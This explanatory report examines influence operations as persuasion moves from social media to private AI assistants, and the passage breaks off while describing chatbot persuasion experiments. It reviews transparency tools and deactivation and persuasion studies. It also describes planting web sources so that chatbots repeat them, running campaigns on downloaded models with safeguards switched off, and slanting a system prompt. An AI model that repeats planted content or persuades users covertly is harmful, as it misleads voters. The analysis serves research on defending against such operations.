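# Influence operations when persuasion moves from social media to private AI assistants

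## How influence on social media was observed, and what private AI conversations hide

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway public opinion or a political outcome while hiding who is behind it or what they want. States, political groups and paid contractors run such operations. They became a large field of research after 2016, when the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, used Facebook to influence the US presidential election. For roughly a decade, that research was mostly about social media, where anyone could see the posts, the accounts and much of the advertising. Many people now also ask chatbots political questions, and normally only the user and the company that runs the chatbot can read those conversations.

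An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that people use one-to-one for anything from recipes to tax rules. A companion app, such as Character.AI or Replika, is a chatbot designed for an ongoing personal relationship. Their uses overlap despite the difference in design, since some people confide in assistants and some talk politics with companions.

An influence operation differs from ordinary campaigning in that it hides who is behind it or what they intend. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defined the term this way in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) and still used nearly the same wording in August 2026. The material an operation spreads may be true. The *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes a Russian network that promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles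 about a Russian official.

*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers, shows that platforms define manipulation differently. Twitter's 2018 definition covered only manipulation by governments and actors linked to them, Reddit's covers spam and vote manipulation, and Google has not published one. Adding up the companies' counts of operations therefore would not give a meaningful total.

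### What outsiders could see on social media

Outsiders could see influence on social media through several means, together called platform transparency. The simplest was the public post, which showed its author, date, and counts of likes and shares. Research data interfaces let programs collect millions of these posts. Advertisement archives are searchable libraries of political advertisements, usually with the sponsor's name and rough figures for spending and audience. Companies also published takedown reports on the networks they had removed. Facebook began issuing these after the 2016 election, and in October 2018 Twitter opened a public archive of data from operations it had identified.

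A takedown report contains information that no outsider could find alone. In one entry from August 2026, Meta lists 8 Facebook accounts, 24 Pages and 6 Instagram accounts run from France and Spain for audiences in France and several African countries. The Pages had about 184,200 followers, and the operators had spent around $21,400 on advertisements. Meta traced the work to freelancers, probably hired by Russian individuals. The company also publishes technical traces of such networks so that other investigators can search for them elsewhere. But follower counts are a poor guide to influence, since a follower may never read a post and may not be a real person.

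Outsiders could also find campaigns themselves. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (Cinus, Luceri and Minici, 2024) searched posts about the US election for accounts that behaved too much alike. The posts dated from May and June 2024, with about 46,000 from Facebook, 6 million from X and 4.3 million from Telegram.

One test compared the links that accounts shared. The researchers took every account that had shared at least ten different links and scored each pair of accounts on how much their links overlapped, giving less weight to links that many accounts shared. They then removed weak ties and poorly connected accounts until only dense clusters remained. Because a web address is the same on every platform, this test could also match an account on Telegram with one on X. It found clusters that systematically promoted Russian-affiliated media on Telegram and X. Another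 test compared the wording of posts made within a day of each other. The researchers kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, and flagged the most central 0.5% of accounts in the resulting network.

Such a pattern is evidence of coordination, but not necessarily of deception. Activists also post the same link at the same hour, and Mannocci and colleagues cite the Arab Spring protests as an example of open, legitimate coordination. To learn who was behind a cluster of accounts, outsiders generally had to rely on the platform, which holds login and payment records, or on a mistake by the operators.

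AI may be weakening these methods. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that repetition exposed older networks of fake accounts and that AI has eroded much of that advantage. Meta found generative AI in every network in its August report, yet holds that detection by behaviour still works. These positions are partly compatible because they rest on different evidence. The Regulatory Review relies mainly on a study of text, in which AI-written election disinformation passed for human journalism more than half the time, while Meta relies on technical indicators and the connections between accounts. A campaign that rewords every post would evade a check for similar wording, but a check for shared links could still catch it. However, Meta can count only the networks it caught, which weakens its case.

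Researchers had lost some of this visibility before chatbots became a serious concern. CrowdTangle, a free Meta tool, let researchers, watchdog groups and journalists follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram as they spread. According to Meta's *CrowdTangle* notice, the tool ended on 14 August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. Ortutay (2024) reported that researchers and nonprofits had protested. Cinus and colleagues had used CrowdTangle for their Facebook data, and their published paper describes it as defunct.

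Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, initially covered Pages, groups and events, but only those personal profiles that were verified or had at least 25,000 followers, according to The Washington Times (2024). Applicants had to belong to a university or a nonprofit with research as a core activity, which excluded commercial newsrooms. Meta has also moved from quarterly to twice-yearly transparency reports since the start of 2026. The US government may also have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations, Jackson said when introducing an interview in Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*.

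Even at its best, platform transparency showed far more about what people posted than about what others saw. Studies of who saw which posts during the 2020 US election needed Meta's cooperation, and *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's independent observer as saying that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Private AI conversations also lack the public posts that researchers could study on social media.

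### Four routes to a person through a chatbot

The company that provides a chatbot has the most direct way to influence its users. It can change the training, which shapes how the model responds, or the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that users normally do not see. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) contains a harmless example. France called a snap election that summer, and Claude, whose training data ended in April, could not give correct information about the timing. Anthropic edited the system prompt and added a banner to make Claude clearer about the limits of its knowledge, and its answers to election questions changed. An edit that favoured one candidate would work the same way and would reach everyone who asked. Outsiders could notice a difference by asking the same questions before and after the edit, but they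 could not tell a deliberate slant from a side effect of an update.

Someone outside the company can instead influence what the chatbot reads by creating planted sources, which are web pages published so that chatbots will repeat them. Researchers also call this practice LLM grooming, after the large language models inside chatbots. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes a sham American institute that published more than 100 unsigned reports in just over a week, apparently for this purpose.

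Intent can be hard to establish. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, describes how Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overview repeated a false accusation from a Russia-linked video in October 2026. Brandt thinks the operators may have benefited by accident. The story was so new that no authoritative rebuttal existed, which researchers call a data void.

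Outsiders caught that episode because the video was public and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, questioned the chatbots. NewsGuard could not learn how many voters had asked the same thing, but the providers could have looked that up in their own records. Providers also have some means of prevention. Meta says it filters material from known influence operations out of its training data, but this filter cannot stop undiscovered operations or pages that a chatbot fetches from the web while answering.

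An interested party can also build a persuasive chatbot and attract users through advertisements, links or app stores. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) raised this possibility early, noting that propagandists might adapt a smaller model specifically for persuasion. Users see a helpful adviser or a friendly character and may not know who pays for it. Outsiders can find the listing or advertisement and talk to the chatbot themselves, but it may respond differently to them than to the people it was built to reach. If the operator runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the model's original developer cannot see the conversations.

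In the remaining route, operators ask an assistant to write posts and comments, then publish them on social media under false names. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to promote a supposed research institute on X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram. OpenAI saw the prompts, which were in Russian and included requests to remove traces of Russian from the English text. The posts were public, though few people saw them. Together, the prompts and posts revealed far more than either would have alone.

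That double view depends on the operator using a company's service. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports on campaigns run with downloadable Chinese models, mostly with the safeguards switched off. No provider could read those prompts. The fake accounts still appeared on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, where older detection methods could find them.

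| Route | What the user sees | What the provider sees | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider changes training or the system prompt | The answers, normally not the instructions | Everything | Changes in answers to test questions, without the cause |
| Someone plants sources | The answer, sometimes with citations | Which pages the chatbot used, and how often | The planted pages and the answers to test questions, but not the number of people misled |
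| Someone builds a persuasive chatbot | The chatbot, perhaps not its sponsor | Everything, if the operator rents the model; nothing, if the operator downloaded it | The advertisement or app listing, and their own test conversations |
| Someone has an assistant write public posts | The posts, not their origin | The prompts, unless the operator downloaded the model | The posts and signs of coordination |

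### What privacy takes away from a campaign

Privacy also makes it harder to sway the public. Anthropic argued in December 2024 that social media platforms raise or lower the visibility of content in ranked feeds, whereas a chatbot talks to one person at a time, which lowers the risk of amplification. A false claim made in a conversation spreads only if the user repeats it. Coordinated networks also put much of their work into making a view look popular, and a private conversation has no like counts or approving replies to inflate. Privacy benefits users directly as well, because it keeps employers, and not only researchers, from reading their conversations.

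The argument is strongest for falsehoods that depend on sharing. In Iyer's summary of the 2020 studies, most content on Facebook reached people by broadcast from Pages, while misinformation relied more on chains of people passing it on, and a small minority of users did most of this sharing. That kind of spread is harder without a share button. Another experiment in the same project approximated this condition by hiding reshared posts from some users' feeds. Those users saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but the researchers found no significant difference in political polarization. Cutting amplification clearly reduced exposure, but it is much less certain whether it protected anyone's opinions.

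The argument has little force against a provider's own decisions. A system prompt applies to every conversation at once, so a slanted instruction can reach users without anyone sharing it. Planted sources can have a similar reach, because several chatbots may draw on the same page. Anthropic was also describing a product that produced only text and had no information from after April 2024, whereas the assistants in Brandt's example were repeating a video less than a day old.

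Posts that spread on social media also leave a public record. X suspended the account that had posted that video, though only after more than 850,000 views. Jackson and Hendrix describe how researchers at Clemson University traced other fabricated stories from the same Russian group through social media and into Google searches. When someone hears a falsehood from a chatbot, the conversation leaves no such public record, and strangers cannot reply to correct it.

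### How experiments measure influence

Seeing a campaign does not reveal whether it changed anyone's mind. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question. Researchers run experiments to measure such effects. An invented example can explain the terms they use.

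Suppose researchers want to know whether a month without an AI assistant changes affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. They recruit 1,000 users, who rate both parties from 0 to 100. A computer picks 500 of them at random, and the researchers offer these people money to stop using the assistant. The other 500 carry on as before. Because of this random assignment, the two groups should start out much alike, even in ways the researchers did not measure. If users had decided for themselves whether to quit, those who quit might already have been less partisan.

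After a month, the average gap is 50 points among those who carried on and 48 among those who got the offer. The 2-point difference is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to quit, whether or not a person quit.

A two-point effect is hard to interpret without knowing how widely people's answers differ. The standard deviation (SD) measures the typical spread of answers in a group. If the SD here is 20 points, the effect is 2 divided by 20, or 0.10 SD, which researchers can compare with results from studies that used other scales. A shift this small would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile.

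Now suppose only 400 of the 500 took the offer and quit, while everyone in the other group kept using the assistant. If the offer had no effect on the 100 who ignored it, the whole 2-point difference came from the 400. Dividing 2 points by 0.8, the share who quit, gives 2.5 points, or 0.125 SD. This is the complier effect, the estimated effect on people who quit because of their assignment. It doesn't cover people who wouldn't quit for such a payment, and they may be the heaviest users.

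Chance also leaves a margin of error. With 1,000 people, the 95% confidence interval around the 2-point drop runs from a drop of about 4.5 points to a rise of about 0.5. Because the interval includes zero, this study could not show that quitting had any effect. Detecting an effect of this size takes many more participants. The Facebook part of the 2020 election project had 19,857, as Iyer reports. It randomly assigned 27% of them to be paid $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, while the rest were paid $25 to stay off for one week. The researchers used instrumental variables to account for people who broke the agreement. Dividing by 0.8 is the simplest case of that method. With this larger sample, they could detect a fall of 0.098 SD in knowledge of recent news, almost exactly the size of the effect that the invented study was too small to confirm.

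## Experiments that paid people to leave social media or AI assistants

The Facebook study that detected the fall in news knowledge was a deactivation experiment, in which randomly chosen participants are paid to stop using a service and compared with people who keep using it. The method is appealing for studying AI assistants because it doesn't require access to private conversations. But it measures the effect of a whole service, and an influence operation is normally a very small part of one.

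### How the 2020 study worked

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, ran the Facebook experiment with 19,857 users and a matching one with 15,585 Instagram users. Meta put survey invitations in people's feeds in late August and early September 2020. The survey asked those who clicked whether they would accept $25 to stay away for one week, and whether they would accept $150 to stay away for six. Only people who were willing went on to a baseline survey and random assignment, which gave 27% of them the six-week offer.

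A six-week place cost six times as much as a one-week place, so making the six-week group smaller gave more precision per dollar. The comparison group was supposed to carry on as normal, but it was given a paid week to make the two groups' experience as alike as possible, so that neither had a special reason to drop out or to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

Meta closed the accounts on 23 and 24 September. It reopened the comparison group's accounts on 30 September and the deactivation group's on 4 November, the day after the election, so the groups differed for five weeks. Messenger and WhatsApp kept working throughout. Participants could log back in at any time and lose the payment, but the researchers still asked those who did to finish the surveys. Without them, the deactivation group would have included only users who found it easy to stay away.

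Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the study, of whom 673,388 clicked and 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate. The final sample, limited to people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day, was under 0.2% of those invited. Liberals and people who engaged with civic content were overrepresented. The researchers reweighted the sample to match Facebook's users on party, race, education and activity, but this could not correct for the absence of people who refused the offers.

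Besides surveying participants, the researchers matched them to state voting records and public records of campaign donations. Several thousand volunteers also let the researchers track which apps they used. Meta paid for the study and employed some of its authors, but the lead academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

In the invented example of the 500 people offered money to quit an assistant, each person either quit or did not. Real users slip, so Allcott and colleagues gave each participant a compliance score:

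compliance = (average use in the comparison group − own use) ÷ average use in the comparison group

A person counts as using the platform on a given day if they opened it and saw at least five pieces of content. Each person's reduction in use is measured against the comparison group's average, so someone who never used the platform scores 1 and someone who used it on as many days as the average comparison group member scores 0. On a typical day, about 90% of the comparison group used the platform, against about 15% of the deactivation group. The offer therefore cut daily use by (0.90 − 0.15) ÷ 0.90, or about 83%.

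The complier effect is the difference between the two groups divided by 0.83, so the fall of 0.098 SD in news knowledge corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.08 SD between the groups as assigned. The regression also adjusted for people's baseline answers, which makes the estimate more precise. All effects below from this study are complier effects.

### What changed in the five weeks before the election

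People who left Facebook knew less about the news. They were less likely to know that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court, or that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan. They also seemed slightly better at telling false stories from true ones, by 0.042 SD, and less inclined to believe that millions of fraudulent votes had been cast. That gain was not statistically significant under the stricter threshold the researchers set because they were testing many outcomes, some of which could look significant by luck. College graduates in the comparison group scored more than 0.5 SD above non-graduates on both news knowledge and telling false stories from true ones.

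Affective polarization fell by 0.031 SD in the Facebook experiment and 0.030 SD in the Instagram experiment, but neither change was statistically significant. One estimate is that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so the Facebook figure equals about a year and a half of growth. That would be a respectable effect for five weeks away if it were real. Issue polarization, the distance between the two parties' supporters on policy questions, moved even less, and the confidence intervals excluded a change of more than 0.04 SD in either direction.

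The near-zero average effect on issue polarization may combine two opposite effects. Leaving Facebook increased issue polarization among strong Democrats and, less certainly, reduced it among strong Republicans, as would be expected if both groups had moved slightly toward Democratic positions. A campaign that pushed everyone in the same direction could therefore leave average polarization unchanged. To detect such a campaign, an experiment would have to measure which way people's views moved as well as how far apart they were.

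Political participation changed most, falling by 0.167 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.090 SD among those who left Instagram, mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Part of this drop is close to automatic, since people without a Facebook account have fewer places to post. The researchers detected no change in turnout, either in people's own reports or in official voting records.

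The result for votes is harder to dismiss. Leaving Facebook reduced Donald Trump's net support by as much as if 1.3% of his voters had switched to Joe Biden, which is enough to matter in a close election. The effect narrowly missed the stricter threshold, and Allcott and colleagues give a good reason for caution. Opinions of Trump barely moved, and a shift in opinion that small would normally go with a change in votes about a third as large as the one they found.

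The experiment compared Facebook with the mixture of things people did instead, and a different mixture could have given different results. Members of the comparison group whose phones the researchers tracked spent about 43 minutes a day in the Facebook app. People who left spent about 8 extra minutes a day on other social apps such as YouTube and Twitter, 2 on Instagram and 1 on news apps. The remaining three-quarters of the time went to other apps and unrecorded activities. People who left also reported getting political information slightly less often, by just over one occasion a week from an average of 26.

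Leaving also improved people's mood a little. In the same experiments, an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who deactivated Facebook and 0.041 among those who deactivated Instagram (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*).

### Other elections and other countries

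A smaller American study had a different result on polarization. Some of the same economists recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and studied the effect of four weeks off the platform, according to Space Daily's *When economists paid about 2,800 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts* (2026). Issue polarization fell significantly, by 0.10 SD, while affective polarization fell by 0.06 SD, which was not significant. The 2020 experiment, with seven times as many people, ruled out an effect on issue polarization of even half the 2018 estimate.

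Allcott and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that a presidential election fills television, conversation and the rest of the internet with politics, so leaving one platform removes a smaller share of the political content a person encounters. The other is that the two studies asked about different issues. Evidence from France fits the first explanation but doesn't prove it. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports a deactivation experiment during the 2022 French presidential election that found no overall effect on political or social polarization. Participants who left Facebook felt better and knew less about politics. The researchers also sent them brief informational messages to make up for the lost knowledge, but these had little success.

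The loss of knowledge is the most consistent finding in this literature. It appeared in both American studies, in France, and in an experiment with 556 participants in Bosnia and Herzegovina. People evidently learn things about the news from Facebook that they do not bother to find out elsewhere.

WhatsApp is closer to a private AI conversation than other social media are, because it has individual and group chats instead of a ranked public feed. *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections* describes three coordinated experiments in Brazil, India and South Africa. For four weeks before each country's elections, the researchers paid people either to avoid photos, videos and other multimedia on WhatsApp or to limit their use of it to ten minutes a day. Participants saw less misinformation and fewer uncivil political discussions, but they also kept up less well with political news. Their political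 attitudes did not change.

Changing what people see without removing the platform has produced the same pattern. Iyer summarises two sister experiments from the 2020 project that altered Facebook feeds for about three months. One showed posts in chronological order instead of ranking them, which raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. The other reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither measurably changed polarization. One likely reason is that politics makes up only a small part of what most people see on Facebook. Three months may also be too short to undo opinions formed over years.

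Most of this evidence comes from a handful of countries, but a much wider study is under way. In *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut their social media use for two weeks. They will measure news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes towards other groups and well-being, and compare countries by income, inequality and strength of democracy. *Nature* accepted the design before the main data collection, which removes the temptation to publish only striking results. Data collection was to run throughout 2026, and the team had published no results by early December. It has also withheld its pilot results so that others can try to predict the outcome.

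### Political advertisements and Russian accounts on the feed

Removing political advertisements comes closer to testing organised persuasion than removing a whole platform does. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, part of the 2020 project, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the election. The experiment covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They detected no effect on knowledge, polarization, the perceived legitimacy of the election, participation, opinions of the candidates or turnout, among either Democrats or Republicans.

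This may be because most presidential advertisements went to the party's own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money. Few campaigns were trying to reach undecided voters with a steady stream of arguments, so removing the advertisements was a poor test of what that would do. The advertisers were also open about who they were, unlike influence operations, which by definition conceal who is behind them.

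The best-known evidence on an actual influence operation concerns the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, linked repeated surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their timelines. They could identify the Russian posts because the accounts behind them were known by then. A comparable study of chatbots would need both people's chat histories and a way to recognise which answers an operation had influenced.

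Extrapolating from their sample, Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the Russian campaign in the eight months before the election. But 1% of the users in the study accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% for 98%. In the month before the election, the average participant had about 4 Russian posts a day in their timeline, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median participant had none. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the posts mainly reached people who were likely to vote for Trump anyway.

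The researchers then looked at whether people with more exposure changed their views more between April and the election. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and positions on eight policy issues, how far apart people thought the candidates were, or voting. In their model, Trump's vote was 0.18 percentage points lower with the exposure people actually had than with none, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher.

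This finding deserves its prominence, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Nobody assigned exposure at random, so people who saw many Russian posts may have differed from others in ways that hid an effect. The study was also fairly small. For nearly every issue outcome, Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 SD, twice the fall in issue polarization in the 2018 Facebook study, but they would not have detected an effect of 0.05 SD. They also studied only Twitter posts, while the Russian effort in 2016 included Facebook. The study does firmly establish that exposure was concentrated, which alone makes a large effect on the whole electorate unlikely.

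This reassurance carries over only partly to chatbots. Most people who saw the Russian posts came across them by accident among hundreds of others, usually because someone they followed had retweeted them. Someone who asks an assistant about a candidate has chosen the subject and may read only that one answer. An answer shaped by a planted source could therefore have more effect per exposure than a tweet, even if far fewer people see it.

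### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the deactivation design to chatbots in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to give them up for one day, a token break like the paid week in the Facebook study. The pay was $40 a week.

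Meta could switch off its users' accounts, but Zhao and colleagues had no such help from OpenAI, so participants installed a Chrome extension that blocked 36 web addresses belonging to AI assistants. The extension also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which includes those started on a phone. The researchers would learn about the use of other assistants on a phone only if participants told them. By these measures, 81% of those who finished the two-week break complied fully.

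Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD relative to the comparison group and was still 0.16 SD lower two weeks after people could use AI again. People in the two-week group reported more social support and more in-person contact. They did not work noticeably longer hours, and their general mood did not change significantly.

These people had mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection, so the result does not come from losing a substitute friend, as it might with companion apps. Some participants wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues suggest that asking each other for everyday help brings people together, and that an assistant removes the need to ask. About 8% of participants in the two-week group described turning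 to people in this way, which makes the explanation plausible but does not show that it accounts for the whole effect.

The estimate is uncertain. If blocking AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3 times in 100, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 SD. Dropout is a bigger worry. In the two-week group, 14% did not complete the final survey of the intervention, compared with 26% in the comparison group, perhaps because people in the comparison group stood to receive much less money. In the Facebook experiment the gap was about 2 percentage points. If the people who left the comparison group were unusually sociable, those who remained would look lonelier, and the benefit of quitting AI would look larger than it was. If those who left were unusually lonely, the benefit would look smaller. Reweighting the data to account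 for dropout gave similar results, but it can adjust only for characteristics the researchers measured.

Zhao and colleagues showed that researchers can take assistants away from regular users for two weeks without the provider's cooperation and get most of them to comply. They measured no political outcomes, and it is still unknown whether two weeks without an assistant changes what people know about politics, how they feel about the other party or how they vote.

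The social finding could still matter for politics. People who ask a colleague instead of a chatbot may also hear the colleague's opinions, which might change their attitudes regardless of what the chatbot had told them. A political version of the experiment would have to separate the effect of talking to people more from the effect of losing the chatbot's answers.

### Chatbots compared with web search

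What people learn after giving up an AI assistant depends on what they use instead. For political questions, a search engine is a likely substitute, and several experiments have compared the two directly.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) begins with a survey of 2,499 people taken just after the British general election of July 2024. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about current affairs or politics in the previous four weeks, which the researchers equate to 13% of eligible voters. Asked separately where they got political information, only 9% of people named chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 36% for social media.

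The researchers, most of whom worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, then ran a trial with 1,147 other people. Each participant researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and others used a search engine. Everyone rated 16 statements, half of them true and half false, on a seven-point scale before and after the research. The topics each person had not researched served as a further comparison.

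Researching with either a chatbot or web search increased people's belief in true statements and reduced their belief in false ones by about the same amount. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users. Both groups also moved somewhat towards progressive positions. Without the search group for comparison, readers might have attributed that shift to chatbots specifically.

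The paper's title claims slightly more than the trial can support. On the statistical model's scale, research improved people's ability to tell true from false by 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. The whole interval should fit inside that range to establish that the two tools are equivalent, but it extends well beyond it on both sides. The data are compatible with chatbots being anywhere from about a third worse than search to 50% better.

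A further trial with 1,711 people tested instructions that a provider could put in a system prompt. The researchers told GPT-4o either to agree with the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed people's ability to tell true from false statements more than the ordinary version did. This is useful evidence about misinformation but a poor test of persuasion. When a chatbot argues for one side with half the participants and the opposite side with the rest, shifts towards its position largely cancel out unless the researchers measure whether each person moved in the direction the chatbot argued, and how far.

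American experiments give similar results on learning. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no outside help for questions on crime rates and vaccine safety. The ChatGPT group learned more than the group with no help, and on most measures did about as well as the Google group. Before the November 2024 votes, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested BallotBot, a chatbot they built with access to California's official voter guide, against a digital version of the guide. Voters who used BallotBot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident.

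All these experiments asked people to look something up. Outside an experiment, a person who gives up an assistant may not look it up at all. Something similar happened when people left Facebook and their knowledge of the news fell. Luettgau and colleagues also note that they tested chatbots from a time when most could not search the web, and that search engines have since added AI-written summaries. A political deactivation experiment would have to block those summaries too, or many participants would replace one AI system with another.

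### How many people a political version would need

An experiment on the political effects of assistants should be large enough to detect an effect of about 0.03 standard deviations (SD). The closest guide is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which measured a shift of 0.034 SD.

Suppose researchers split N people into two equal groups and compare their average answers once, without using any other information about them. With answers in SD units, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is 2 ÷ √N. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. The effect d must therefore equal 5.6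 ÷ √N, which rearranges to:

N = (5.6 ÷ d)²

Reliably detecting an effect of 0.03 SD would take about 35,000 people. With 625 people, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect is 5.6 ÷ √625, or about 0.22 SD.

| Effect to detect | A result of about this size | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 SD | The effect that Zhao and colleagues designed their study to detect | 350 |
| 0.10 SD | The fall in issue polarization in the 2018 Facebook study | 3,100 |
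| 0.06 SD | The improvement in mood after leaving Facebook | 8,700 |
| 0.03 SD | The shift that Velez and colleagues measured | 35,000 |
| 0.005 SD | A campaign that moves 1% of users by 0.5 SD | 1,250,000 |

Zhao and colleagues could detect a fall of 0.10 SD in loneliness with only 625 people because they surveyed the same people several times and analysed the change in each person's answers. Political researchers can do the same. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 between people's answers before and after the experiment, which is reasonable for feelings about parties, adjusting for the earlier answers would cut the required sample by 64%.

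Other practical problems increase the required sample size. If only 81% comply, an effect of 0.03 SD on those who quit shrinks to about 0.024 SD across the whole group, and the required sample rises from 35,000 to about 53,000. If a fifth of participants also drop out, it rises to about 66,000. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers lowers it to about 24,000, which is still larger than the Facebook experiment and almost forty times the size of the study that blocked AI assistants.

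Even the Facebook experiment might well have missed an effect this small. Its confidence interval for affective polarization implies a standard error of about 0.016 SD, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.044 SD or larger. The measured fall of 0.031 SD is below that limit, so the non-significant result does not show that there was no effect.

Recruiting participants would be harder than paying them. At the rates Zhao and colleagues paid, 35,000 participants in two equal groups would receive about $2.3 million in total. They screened 7,900 people to get 625 participants, and at that rate a sample of 35,000 would require screening more than 440,000. Meta solved this problem in 2020 by inviting people through its own feeds. An AI company could do the same inside its chatbot, but researchers would then depend on the company they were studying.

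### Single campaigns, other people and slow change

Even with a large enough sample, a deactivation experiment could not isolate the effect of an influence operation, because deactivation removes everything at once, including accurate answers, errors, help with spreadsheets and anything a campaign has inserted. If an operation reached 1% of an assistant's users and moved each of them by 0.5 SD, a very large effect for politics, the average effect across all users would be 0.005 SD. Detecting that would take more than a million participants. The Russian posts of 2016 were about as concentrated among users as in this example.

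A false page planted to influence an AI assistant may also appear in web search, so someone who gives up ChatGPT and uses a search engine instead could see the same claim there. If both groups see the claim, the experiment would show no difference between them, however persuasive the claim was.

Other people's behaviour limits the method too. In most such trials, one person quits while friends and colleagues carry on, as Felton (2026) points out in a critique of research on social media harms, whereas critics of social media worry about what happens when nearly everyone adopts it. A person who gives up an assistant still reads articles and messages that others wrote with one, and still talks to friends who repeat what their chatbots told them. News organisations do not change their coverage because a few thousand people have left. The effect on society could be larger or smaller than the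 effect on an individual who quits, and researchers cannot find out which by assigning individuals. Assigning whole schools, workplaces or towns would capture more of the effect on society, but researchers would need many such groups and would have to persuade nearly everyone in them to take part.

Slow effects are the hardest for these experiments to detect. Someone who has absorbed a slanted view of a subject over a year of conversations will not lose it in two weeks, so a short break can show no effect even where the influence was real. The AI experiment suggests that duration may matter, since loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, while the amount of daily use made no difference. Allcott and colleagues also do not rule out that Facebook's effect on polarization builds up over a longer period than their five weeks. A year-long break would be a better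 test, but the people willing to accept it would be even less typical of ordinary users. A provider can also change its model or system prompt the day after an experiment ends, and the result might then not apply to the new version.

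## Experiments in which a chatbot was told to persuade

Assigned persuasion experiments, unlike deactivation experiments, can isolate the effect of a single attempt to change someone's mind. Researchers pay people to discuss a set topic with a chatbot instructed to change their opinion, then compare them with people who had no such conversation. Velez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence that chatbots can sway political views comes from experiments like these.

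### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments in the UK, with 76,977 responses, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each participant first rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100. A computer then assigned them at random either to a chatbot that argued for a preset position or to a control group. Participants had to complete at least two exchanges with the chatbot and could complete up to ten. They averaged seven, over about nine minutes, and then rated the statement again.

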